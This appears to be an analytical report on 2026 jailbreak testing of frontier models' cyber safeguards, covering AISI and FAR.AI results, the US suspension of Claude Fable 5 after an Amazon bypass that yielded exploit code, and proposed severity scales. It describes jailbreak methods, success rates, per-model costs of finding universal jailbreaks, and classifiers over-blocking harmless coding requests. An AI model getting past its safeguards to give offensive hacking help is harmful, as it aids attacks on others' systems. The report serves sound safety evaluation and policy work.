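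In 2026 tests of cybersecurity safeguards, AISI found universal jailbreaks of two OpenAI models within hours, while about a thousand hours of attempts on Claude Fable 5 produced none. The testers had different access and defined success differently, which may explain much of the difference in results.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over many turns.

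OpenAI changed the safeguards several times in response. AISI couldn't verify that the final ones worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside specialists had also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every severe cyber jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. This is some evidence that the late changes helped, but it doesn't show whether they stopped AISI's jailbreak.

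GPT-5.6 followed in July, and AISI had extensive grey-box access to it. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that AISI often developed them within hours. Some kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities or developed exploits, which are among the abilities the safeguards are most supposed to restrict.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. Safeguards can stop far more everyday misuse and still fail quickly against experts who can see how they work.

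### The record of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's public bug bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked for a single task, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The attempts averaged 100 an hour, so many were probably quick or automated, and the total may include much less sustained expert work than it seems to.

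Anthropic also used an automated system to try to get Fable 5 to carry out offensive tasks over 400 turns, and the system could keep trying after a block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes most of the tasks as simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. It told SC Media that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the public version on more complex and realistic tasks. The successes still show that determined attackers can get Fable 5 to do some forbidden tasks.

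Anthropic reports that the public version of Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because it falls back to that older model when its classifiers stop an attacker. Opus 4.8 is much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5 but less dangerous.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) is less reassuring about both models. It used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, and a panel of three AI judges rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most of the attacks, but the study concludes that the remaining weakness is larger than the overall figures suggest.

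An average success rate per attempt can understate the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt at a forbidden request has an independent 2% chance of working, someone who makes 50 attempts at the same request has a 64% chance of getting an answer. For such an attacker, the share of requests that eventually succeed matters more than the share of attempts that do.

The bounty had not found every weakness either. SecurityWeek reported that a jailbreak was publicly claimed soon after the launch and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Amazon researchers separately reported a technique that Anthropic then had to block.

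Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, which it says have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released by then. The bounty hunters spent their thousand hours on Fable 5, so their results can't show how long the safeguards on Fable 5.1 or the later Fable 5.2 would hold.

### OpenAI's automated search and the limits of a fix

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 using computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip. That is like running 1,000 of these chips for about 29 days. At a rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour, the search would have cost about $1 million, which is too much for most criminals but well within a government's budget.

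The best jailbreak from this search barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol's skill on CyberGym. The early safeguards cut the success rate there from 83.0% to 10.0%, preventing about 88% of successes, and further fixes cut it to 0%.

That last result applies only to this jailbreak. OpenAI knew what it was trying to block and tested the fix against the same attack, so one would expect a competent fix to bring the result to about 0%. To learn how the new safeguards would do against an attack OpenAI hadn't seen, people who had no part in the fix need to look for new ways past it. AISI's repeated rounds of testing came close to this, and AISI found more universal jailbreaks each time.

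Many jailbreaks may remain even after a very large search, because an automated search tends to find the kinds of attack its designers built it to look for. A person with a different idea may succeed in an afternoon. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. AISI's results suggest that GPT-5.6 fell short of this aim against experts with inside information.

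### What testers found on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI checked whether its earlier fixes still held in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. None of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. Testing variations provides stronger evidence than retesting one jailbreak, because a blocked attacker would probably start by altering an attack that used to work.

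The old attacks and close variants of them had all failed, but when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It put fixes in place for these too and is still testing them.

Four private organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, though they may have found lesser weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't report whether the jailbreaks from its own search would have met these criteria.

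OpenAI may have found jailbreaks that the outsiders missed partly because its own testers had more access. Much of its internal testing used Astra's chain of thought and the safeguards' internal policies, while the private organisations were told which stage had blocked a request. If this difference mattered, giving outsiders the same information could help them find more jailbreaks before release.

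Astra also shows a large improvement when tested without its outer safeguards. It refused 91.5% of OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference well outside the statistical uncertainty. Cybersecurity is still Astra's weakest category on this test. In the two biology categories, Astra refused 97.3% and 98.2% of the prompts, up from 5.8% and 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of the cyber prompts, and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%.

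Some of the improvement in biology came with more refusals of harmless requests. When SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is more mixed, because Mowshowitz noted a fall in jailbreak resistance and SecureBio found biology refusals missing from an early version. Outsiders may also have little time to test such a model. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days after that. Three weeks was enough for SecureBio to find a problem and check the repair, but a test that short can't match months of attempts by attackers after release.

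### The cost of jailbreaking four developers' models

The research organisation FAR.AI has published the most direct comparison between companies. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested flagship models from four developers in July 2026. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts, mostly using methods that were already public.

The tests covered cybersecurity and four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of these five fields.

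| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On the two weaker models, expert jailbreaks were universal far more often than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert jailbreaks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and tries jailbreaks at random, so someone who knows what tends to work would need far fewer attempts.

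The difference between companies matters because attackers can choose which model to use. If Fable 5 refuses to help, they can try Grok 4.5 and may get help for less than the price of a video game. How much this adds to the danger depends on what the model that is cheaper to jailbreak can do.

A newer model isn't necessarily safer. The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Google has moved on to Gemini 4 since the test, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro figures can't show whether Gemini 4's safeguards are better.

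Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, which AISI had broken in six hours, or of GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had broken in every round. OpenAI had changed the safeguards on both models in response to AISI's reports, but the kind of attack probably explains more of the difference. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers are often more powerful and more expensive, and FAR.AI deliberately left them out. Its test therefore shows which models resist cheap and widely available jailbreaks, and FAR.AI presents passing it as a minimum standard.

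Even within this limited group of attacks, a sample of 1,000 could miss many that work. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen jailbreaks works, up to about 0.3% of the whole group could still work, at the 95% confidence level. FAR.AI's methods can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If the sample represented all of them evenly, as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist without contradicting the result. For this reason, FAR.AI reports only a minimum cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

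The headline costs also combine all five fields. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one field. That field might be explosives, so $58 isn't the cost of unlocking help with hacking.

### Whether jailbreaks make models less able

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that models lose less of their ability when jailbroken as they improve. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and earlier studies had found that it could be large. A large tax would give developers some comfort, because a jailbroken model would be much worse at its work.

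Researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. Experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards supplied most of the jailbreaks. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answers and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a sensible attacker would.

Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. These losses are relative to each model's normal score, so a model that usually answered 60% of questions correctly would fall to about 40% with the larger loss and 55% with the smaller. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, did without a jailbreak.

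Stronger models are probably better at understanding convoluted jailbreak prompts and still answering them well. If so, the drop in answer quality that jailbreaks cause should keep shrinking as models improve, and it would be smallest in the models that could do the most harm.

The averages also understate how much of a model's performance a skilled attacker keeps, because they include jailbreaks that such an attacker wouldn't choose. The strongest attack in the study, an automated one that AISI had published in February, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. It got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers on three models. Some other jailbreaks often evaded the classifiers but reduced the model's performance by about a third, so an attacker who had the strongest one would have no reason to use them.

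Zhu and colleagues also found that, in their test on Sonnet 4.5, making this attack better at evading the classifiers did not make the model's answers worse. Developers therefore can't count on stronger safeguards to force attackers into using jailbreaks that degrade the model's answers more.

However, jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning, with an average loss of 21.8% on the set with the hardest reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. With only five sets of questions, this pattern is suggestive at best. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Hacking also takes long reasoning and many actions, so jailbreaks might cause a similar loss there.

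OpenAI's result on CyberGym, however, is more relevant to hacking. The jailbreak lowered the score by only 0.6 percentage points, even though CyberGym tasks can take hundreds of actions. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 also seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. Many jailbreaks may well make models worse at long tasks, but an attacker needs only one that doesn't. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right to recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability when they argue that it is safe to release.

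### Which results can be compared

The published tests of cyber safeguards differ in almost everything that affects how long a jailbreak takes to find:

| Model and tester | Access | Published effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AISI | Not described in detail | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6, AISI | Extensive grey-box access | Often hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
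| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's automated search | Internal | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best jailbreak solved 10.0% of tasks, then none after fixes |
| Claude Fable 5, bug bounty | Public programme | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for single tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | Controlled grey-box access | No hours published | None met OpenAI's criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's automated search | Model's reasoning and internal policies | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |

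The most reliable comparisons come from studies that run the same attacks on every model, such as FAR.AI's ranking of four developers and the Anthropic study of 28 jailbreaks. Even in these studies, the order of the models is more reliable than the exact figures. When FAR.AI estimated its costs in other ways, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking stayed the same.

The two GPU-hour totals aren't comparable. The figure for Astra covers only one measured part of the search, and it counts the computing power used by Astra but not by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers find more with the same computing power. The lower total therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less thoroughly.

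AISI's two results are closer to a fair comparison, because the same institute tested consecutive models from one company. But "within hours" could mean two hours or twenty. AISI may also have had more inside information the second time, and its testers had gained experience with OpenAI's safeguards. Neither model's safeguards held for long, and we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-5.6 was harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.5.

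If bounty hunters found universal jailbreaks at random, at a steady average rate, then going 1,000 hours without finding one, as they did with Fable 5, would make an average of less than about 330 hours per jailbreak unlikely, again at the 95% level. That 330-hour figure is roughly 55 times the six hours AISI took with GPT-5.5.

Differences in the testers' skill and access could explain a gap of that size even if the two models' safeguards were equally strong. In the simplified example of three independent checks, grey-box access alone cut the number of attempts by a factor of more than 130. Fable 5 may well have the stronger safeguards, but measuring the difference would require one team to attack both models with the same access and the same list of forbidden tasks.

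## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks by severity

No tester had reported a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 before its release, but a more limited jailbreak led to its suspension three days later. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to measure its severity. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, and other organisations have proposed their own.

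### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. In the month before, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards. Testers inside and outside the company, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

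Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The law firm Steptoe, citing Axios, says Amazon warned the White House and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to senior officials.

At 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

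The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Stan (2026) noted the next day, in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The government approved Mythos 5 first, on 26 June, for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fable 5's users had gone without it for 19 days, after having access for about three days.

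The less protected model returned first. It had few recipients, and the government could approve them without having to trust the safeguards.

### What the government has said

The government has made little of its reasoning public. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives more of the government's side. It reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

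The order had some support outside the administration. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he agreed with the government and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning", according to Steptoe.

There was a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 uses the same underlying model. If the jailbreak had unlocked those abilities, every extra day of public access could have given attackers new zero-days.

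Officials may also have doubted that a narrow jailbreak would stay narrow. CNAS cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which says that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so it presumably did not consider AISI's universal.

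### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic objected on the day of the order. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and concluded that other models had the same level of ability.

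In that first statement, Anthropic did not mention the exploit code. It described the code on 30 June, after spending two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. By then it had also found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all of which it considers less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It tested at least eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

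If those tests were fair, the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic gives no details of how it ran the comparison. Confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it, so each model should have received the same code with no hint about where to look. Models may also have learned about known vulnerabilities from their training data.

The tests also don't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Amazon's researchers may have tried it only on easy code. To find out whether it gave access to Fable 5's rarer skills, someone would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but it does not describe such a test. Its published evidence mostly covers what the technique had done so far, and the government may have worried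 about what other people could do with it.

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, sided with Anthropic after reading the government's jailbreak report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She said that Anthropic was not paying her. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders routinely find a flaw, fix it and test the repair. She thought developers could not remove a model's ability to help with this without making it worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

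Her argument explains why the safeguards let the requests through, but the answers could still be dangerous, because a test that proves a repair works can also show how to attack an unrepaired system. *CyberDualEval* showed that such tests range from harmless crashes to nearly finished attacks. A small model could reproduce Amazon's example, which suggests that the example was near the harmless end of that range.

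Anthropic also argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, the industry could hardly release anything. This seems right. AISI found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than narrow ones, in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released that model in July. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

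The lack of known cyberattacks using Fable 5 gives Anthropic some support. In its September report, Anthropic listed only one misuse case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, which was illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers without permission). But this doesn't show what would have happened if the June jailbreak had remained usable.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

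Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Once the government placed Fable 5 under these controls, Anthropic needed a federal licence to provide it to a foreign national in another country. Steptoe explains that the same rule applies inside the United States, where giving a foreign national access counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. To keep the models available to everyone, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals affected.

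This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned that the consequences could reach far beyond people who log in to Claude. Many companies build AI models into their sales software or programming tools, and some of these tools switch to the newest model automatically. A company could make a deemed export just by letting a foreign employee use such a tool.

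Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that could call a restricted model and to work out which foreign nationals had access to it. Switching to another model would restore service but might raise new questions about contracts and data. Steptoe concluded that companies should not let anything critical depend on a single model.

Nationality is a poor predictor of who might misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off foreign users, including hospitals, while American criminals could still use the jailbreak. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model, possibly including some who would otherwise have helped repair the safeguards. The full shutdown kept attackers from using the jailbreak by making the model unavailable to everyone.

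Several security specialists criticised the order on these grounds. Steptoe quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the deemed-export controls "just absurd". In an open letter, a group of security leaders led by Alex Stamos urged the government to lift the controls, arguing that the controls took the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

### What the fix cost

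Anthropic worked with the government to train the classifier that now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The model may still answer very rarely, but Anthropic says the answer would not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic didn't publish a result for variations on the technique. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which sent the order, so its opinion carries some weight even though Anthropic reported it.

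The classifier blocks more harmless coding requests, much as Moussouris had predicted. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that the extra blocks affect users who had already found the first version too restrictive. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders can't properly assess the effect on users.

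Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a security writer running into the problem when asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks. The request triggered a classifier, and the system switched the writer to the older Opus 4.8. The anecdote doesn't show that the new classifier was responsible, since the model already had a wide safety margin.

By Anthropic's own reasoning, the new classifier added little protection. The company says that the technique reached only into the safety margin and that weaker models could do the same work. Blocking such a technique mainly sends an attacker to another model. The classifier's larger benefit for Anthropic may have been helping to end the suspension.

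Since launching Fable 5, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of the model's customer data so that it can study jailbreaks and respond to them. It acknowledges that this policy has real downsides with customers, some of whom would presumably prefer that it kept no data.

### The draft severity scale

Developers have to rank jailbreaks because they can't expect to eliminate them. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber points to a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every possible adversarial prompt. But a jailbreak that takes years to find is much less worrying than one that takes an afternoon.

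Software companies have ranked vulnerabilities for nearly two decades with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Anthropic borrowed the idea for its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It published an early draft and invited criticism when Fable 5 returned. It is developing the scale with Amazon, whose report had led to the suspension, and other partners including Microsoft and Google.

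The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. To place a jailbreak, an assessor scores it on four axes:

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
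| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or almost as easy to find |

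Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve skill. Capability gain concerns hacking skill, so the assessor asks whether the answers would help an expert or only a beginner. Ease of weaponisation concerns the skill with AI models needed to use the jailbreak. A jailbreak that took weeks of careful prompting but produced an exploit few people could write would score high for capability gain and low for ease.

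Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain from a jailbreak. Suppose a jailbroken model reports 100 vulnerabilities and only three are real. An attacker would need expert knowledge to pick out the three, so the model has not replaced much of that knowledge.

The emphasis on experts is debatable. An expert would have learned little from the help that AI gave the French-speaking operator in Talos's study, so a jailbreak that unlocked such help might get a low score for capability gain. But if thousands of beginners used the same jailbreak, the combined harm could be large. The breadth score wouldn't necessarily reflect this, because it depends on how many tasks a jailbreak works on, not how many people use it.

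### How the scores combine

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a fixed factor. If, for example, each point tripled the danger, a jailbreak with 3 points for capability gain and 2 for breadth would be 3³ × 3² = 3⁵, or 243, times as dangerous as one with no points on either. Multiplying suits the problem because a technique that helps each attacker twice as much and reaches twice as many attackers should do about four times the harm.

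Capability gain also needs a special rule, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should add no danger, however many people have it. If the axis scores were simply added up, a famous prompt that works instantly on dozens of trivial tasks could get a high total even with a zero for capability gain. Anthropic avoids this by stopping the scoring when capability gain is zero and rating the jailbreak CJS-0.

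In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets the highest severity rating, CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). An example of SQL injection drawn from common tutorials gets the lowest, CJS-0.

An assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for raising it. The jailbreak might have produced something dangerous enough to need an urgent response, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software. It might also exploit a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to protect, or become much worse when combined with another unfixed jailbreak.

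These exceptions compensate for a weakness in adding scores. A jailbreak with 4 points for capability gain and none on the other axes has the same total as a jailbreak with 1 point on each axis. The first might have produced a way into half the world's web servers, while the second might be a minor nuisance. The totals alone would rate them the same, so someone has to be able to raise the first one's rating.

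The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an awkward result. It also means that any error at this stage will overstate the danger, which could lead a developer to block more harmless work than necessary. For an emergency tool, that is probably better than understating the danger.

Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe class, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks.

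### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The flaw was in Log4j, a small component that a huge number of Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could often take control of a server by getting a program running on it to record a specially written piece of text.

Suppose a jailbroken model had found this flaw in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other model or tool could have found it then. The capability gain would have been very large, because the attacker would have had a secret way into servers all over the world. If the technique could find only this one vulnerability, it would have scored zero for breadth. But Anthropic counts a critical new flaw in widely used software as one reason to raise the level, so the final rating could still have been high.

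Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get a current model to find Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability that every scanner detects. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops there and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

Assessed in the same way, the Amazon technique would score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0 if weaker models could do everything it unlocked. An assessor who thought the technique might work on harder code would have to test that before scoring it zero. A shared scale would at least have given both sides this test to run in June, but it couldn't have settled the dispute unless the government also shared its evidence.

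### A baseline that moves

Comparing jailbreaks with existing tools makes the ratings more realistic, but the ratings go out of date as those tools improve. Once an open-weight model can do what a jailbreak of Fable 5 unlocks, the jailbreak's rating falls to zero. The new rating is correct for the jailbreak, but the overall danger has grown because attackers no longer need a jailbreak to get the same help. A government that tracked only the ratings might see fewer severe jailbreaks each year and conclude that the risk was falling.

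The scale also does not define what counts as an existing tool. In June, Anthropic compared Fable 5 with models that could do the work without a jailbreak, which is a fair baseline. Including rival models that attackers must first jailbreak would be much less fair, because two companies with equally capable models could each excuse a jailbreak of their own model by pointing to a jailbreak of the other's.

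But excluding those models would ignore what attackers can really do. In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in at least one dangerous field cost about $58 on average. If such a jailbreak gives help with hacking, attackers can already use that help. Counting the jailbroken model as an existing tool would reflect this, but it would also mean that the developer with the weakest safeguards could lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

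FAR.AI avoids this problem with a different approach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked developers in July and launched a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, made up entirely of defences that some leading developers already use. The standard applies to a company's protections, regardless of how dangerous any one jailbreak is, so a developer can fall short of it even if every jailbreak of its model would rate CJS-0.

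Developers could make severity ratings easier to interpret by publishing the date of each assessment and the models and tools they used for comparison. Readers would then know when a rating needed updating, and could check whether a jailbreak scored low because it unlocked little or because the models and tools it was compared with were already capable.

### Developers grading their own models

Resilient Cyber's main objection is that the companies drafting the scale also make the models it would rate. A developer has reason to prefer a low rating, because a high one could alarm customers, force a costly fix or, after the events of June, prompt the government to intervene.

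The rule against lowering a level helps less than it seems to, because someone first has to choose the four scores. The capability gain score matters most, since a zero there makes the other three irrelevant. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because they would need to know what the model can do without safeguards, and usually only the developer and a few trusted testers have access to the model without them.

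Discoverability has a different problem. A technique gets zero on this axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, but the full score if the reporter publishes it, which gives the developer another reason to keep the reporter quiet. A score of zero also assumes that nobody else has found the technique, and an attacker who had found it would be unlikely to tell the developer. The rating could therefore be wrong from the start, or become wrong as soon as the technique leaks.

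Testers already complain that developers have too much control over what happens to their reports. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he says that the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would give testers firmer grounds for arguing about severity, but it would address the other two complaints only if each level also came with a deadline.

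The newsletter Resilient Cyber notes that for years US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores didn't show whether attackers were exploiting a flaw or could reach the affected machine. The government has since replaced that approach with one that considers such circumstances. The newsletter expects a jailbreak scale to need similar additions, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that controls a company's main systems.

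That comparison is most useful when an outsider hijacks a company's AI agent. It matters less for the jailbreaks that Anthropic's scale covers, in which the user is the attacker and the target belongs to somebody else. A cyber jailbreak is also easier to manage than a software flaw in one respect, because Anthropic can update Fable 5's safeguards for all its users at once, while thousands of organisations must each decide when to install a software patch. A single severity rating may therefore work better for jailbreaks than it did for software.

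### Rival schemes

CNAS wants the government to do the rating. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity. CNAS also uses four axes, but they differ somewhat from Anthropic's:

| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The danger of what the jailbreak unlocks | Capability gain | Unlocks |
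| The range of requests it works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
| Whether it keeps working through long tasks | No separate axis | Depth |
| The effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| How many people can obtain it | Discoverability | Diffusion, which also covers how many can reproduce it |

Depth is a useful addition because serious attacks usually take many steps. Anthropic partly covers depth under breadth, since a broader technique is more likely to work on every step. But a jailbreak could work on many different short questions and still fail in long tasks.

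CNAS also proposes matching the government's response to the severity of the jailbreak. The government could ask for a fix to the jailbreak or to the safeguards as a whole, restrict the model to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. In June the government started with a severe restriction, which became a complete shutdown because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

A government assessor would be more independent of the developers and could compare models from different companies. But it would have its own biases, since officials may face more blame for an attack they failed to prevent than for weeks of lost access to a model. It would also struggle to challenge an order like the one in June, which came from CAISI's parent department.

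Resilient Cyber would prefer an established standards group and suggests OWASP, a nonprofit known for its work on web application security. OWASP is already developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by July. The system covers many problems besides jailbreaks, such as attackers tampering with a model's training data. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the project and acknowledges the bias. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies, so the project would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

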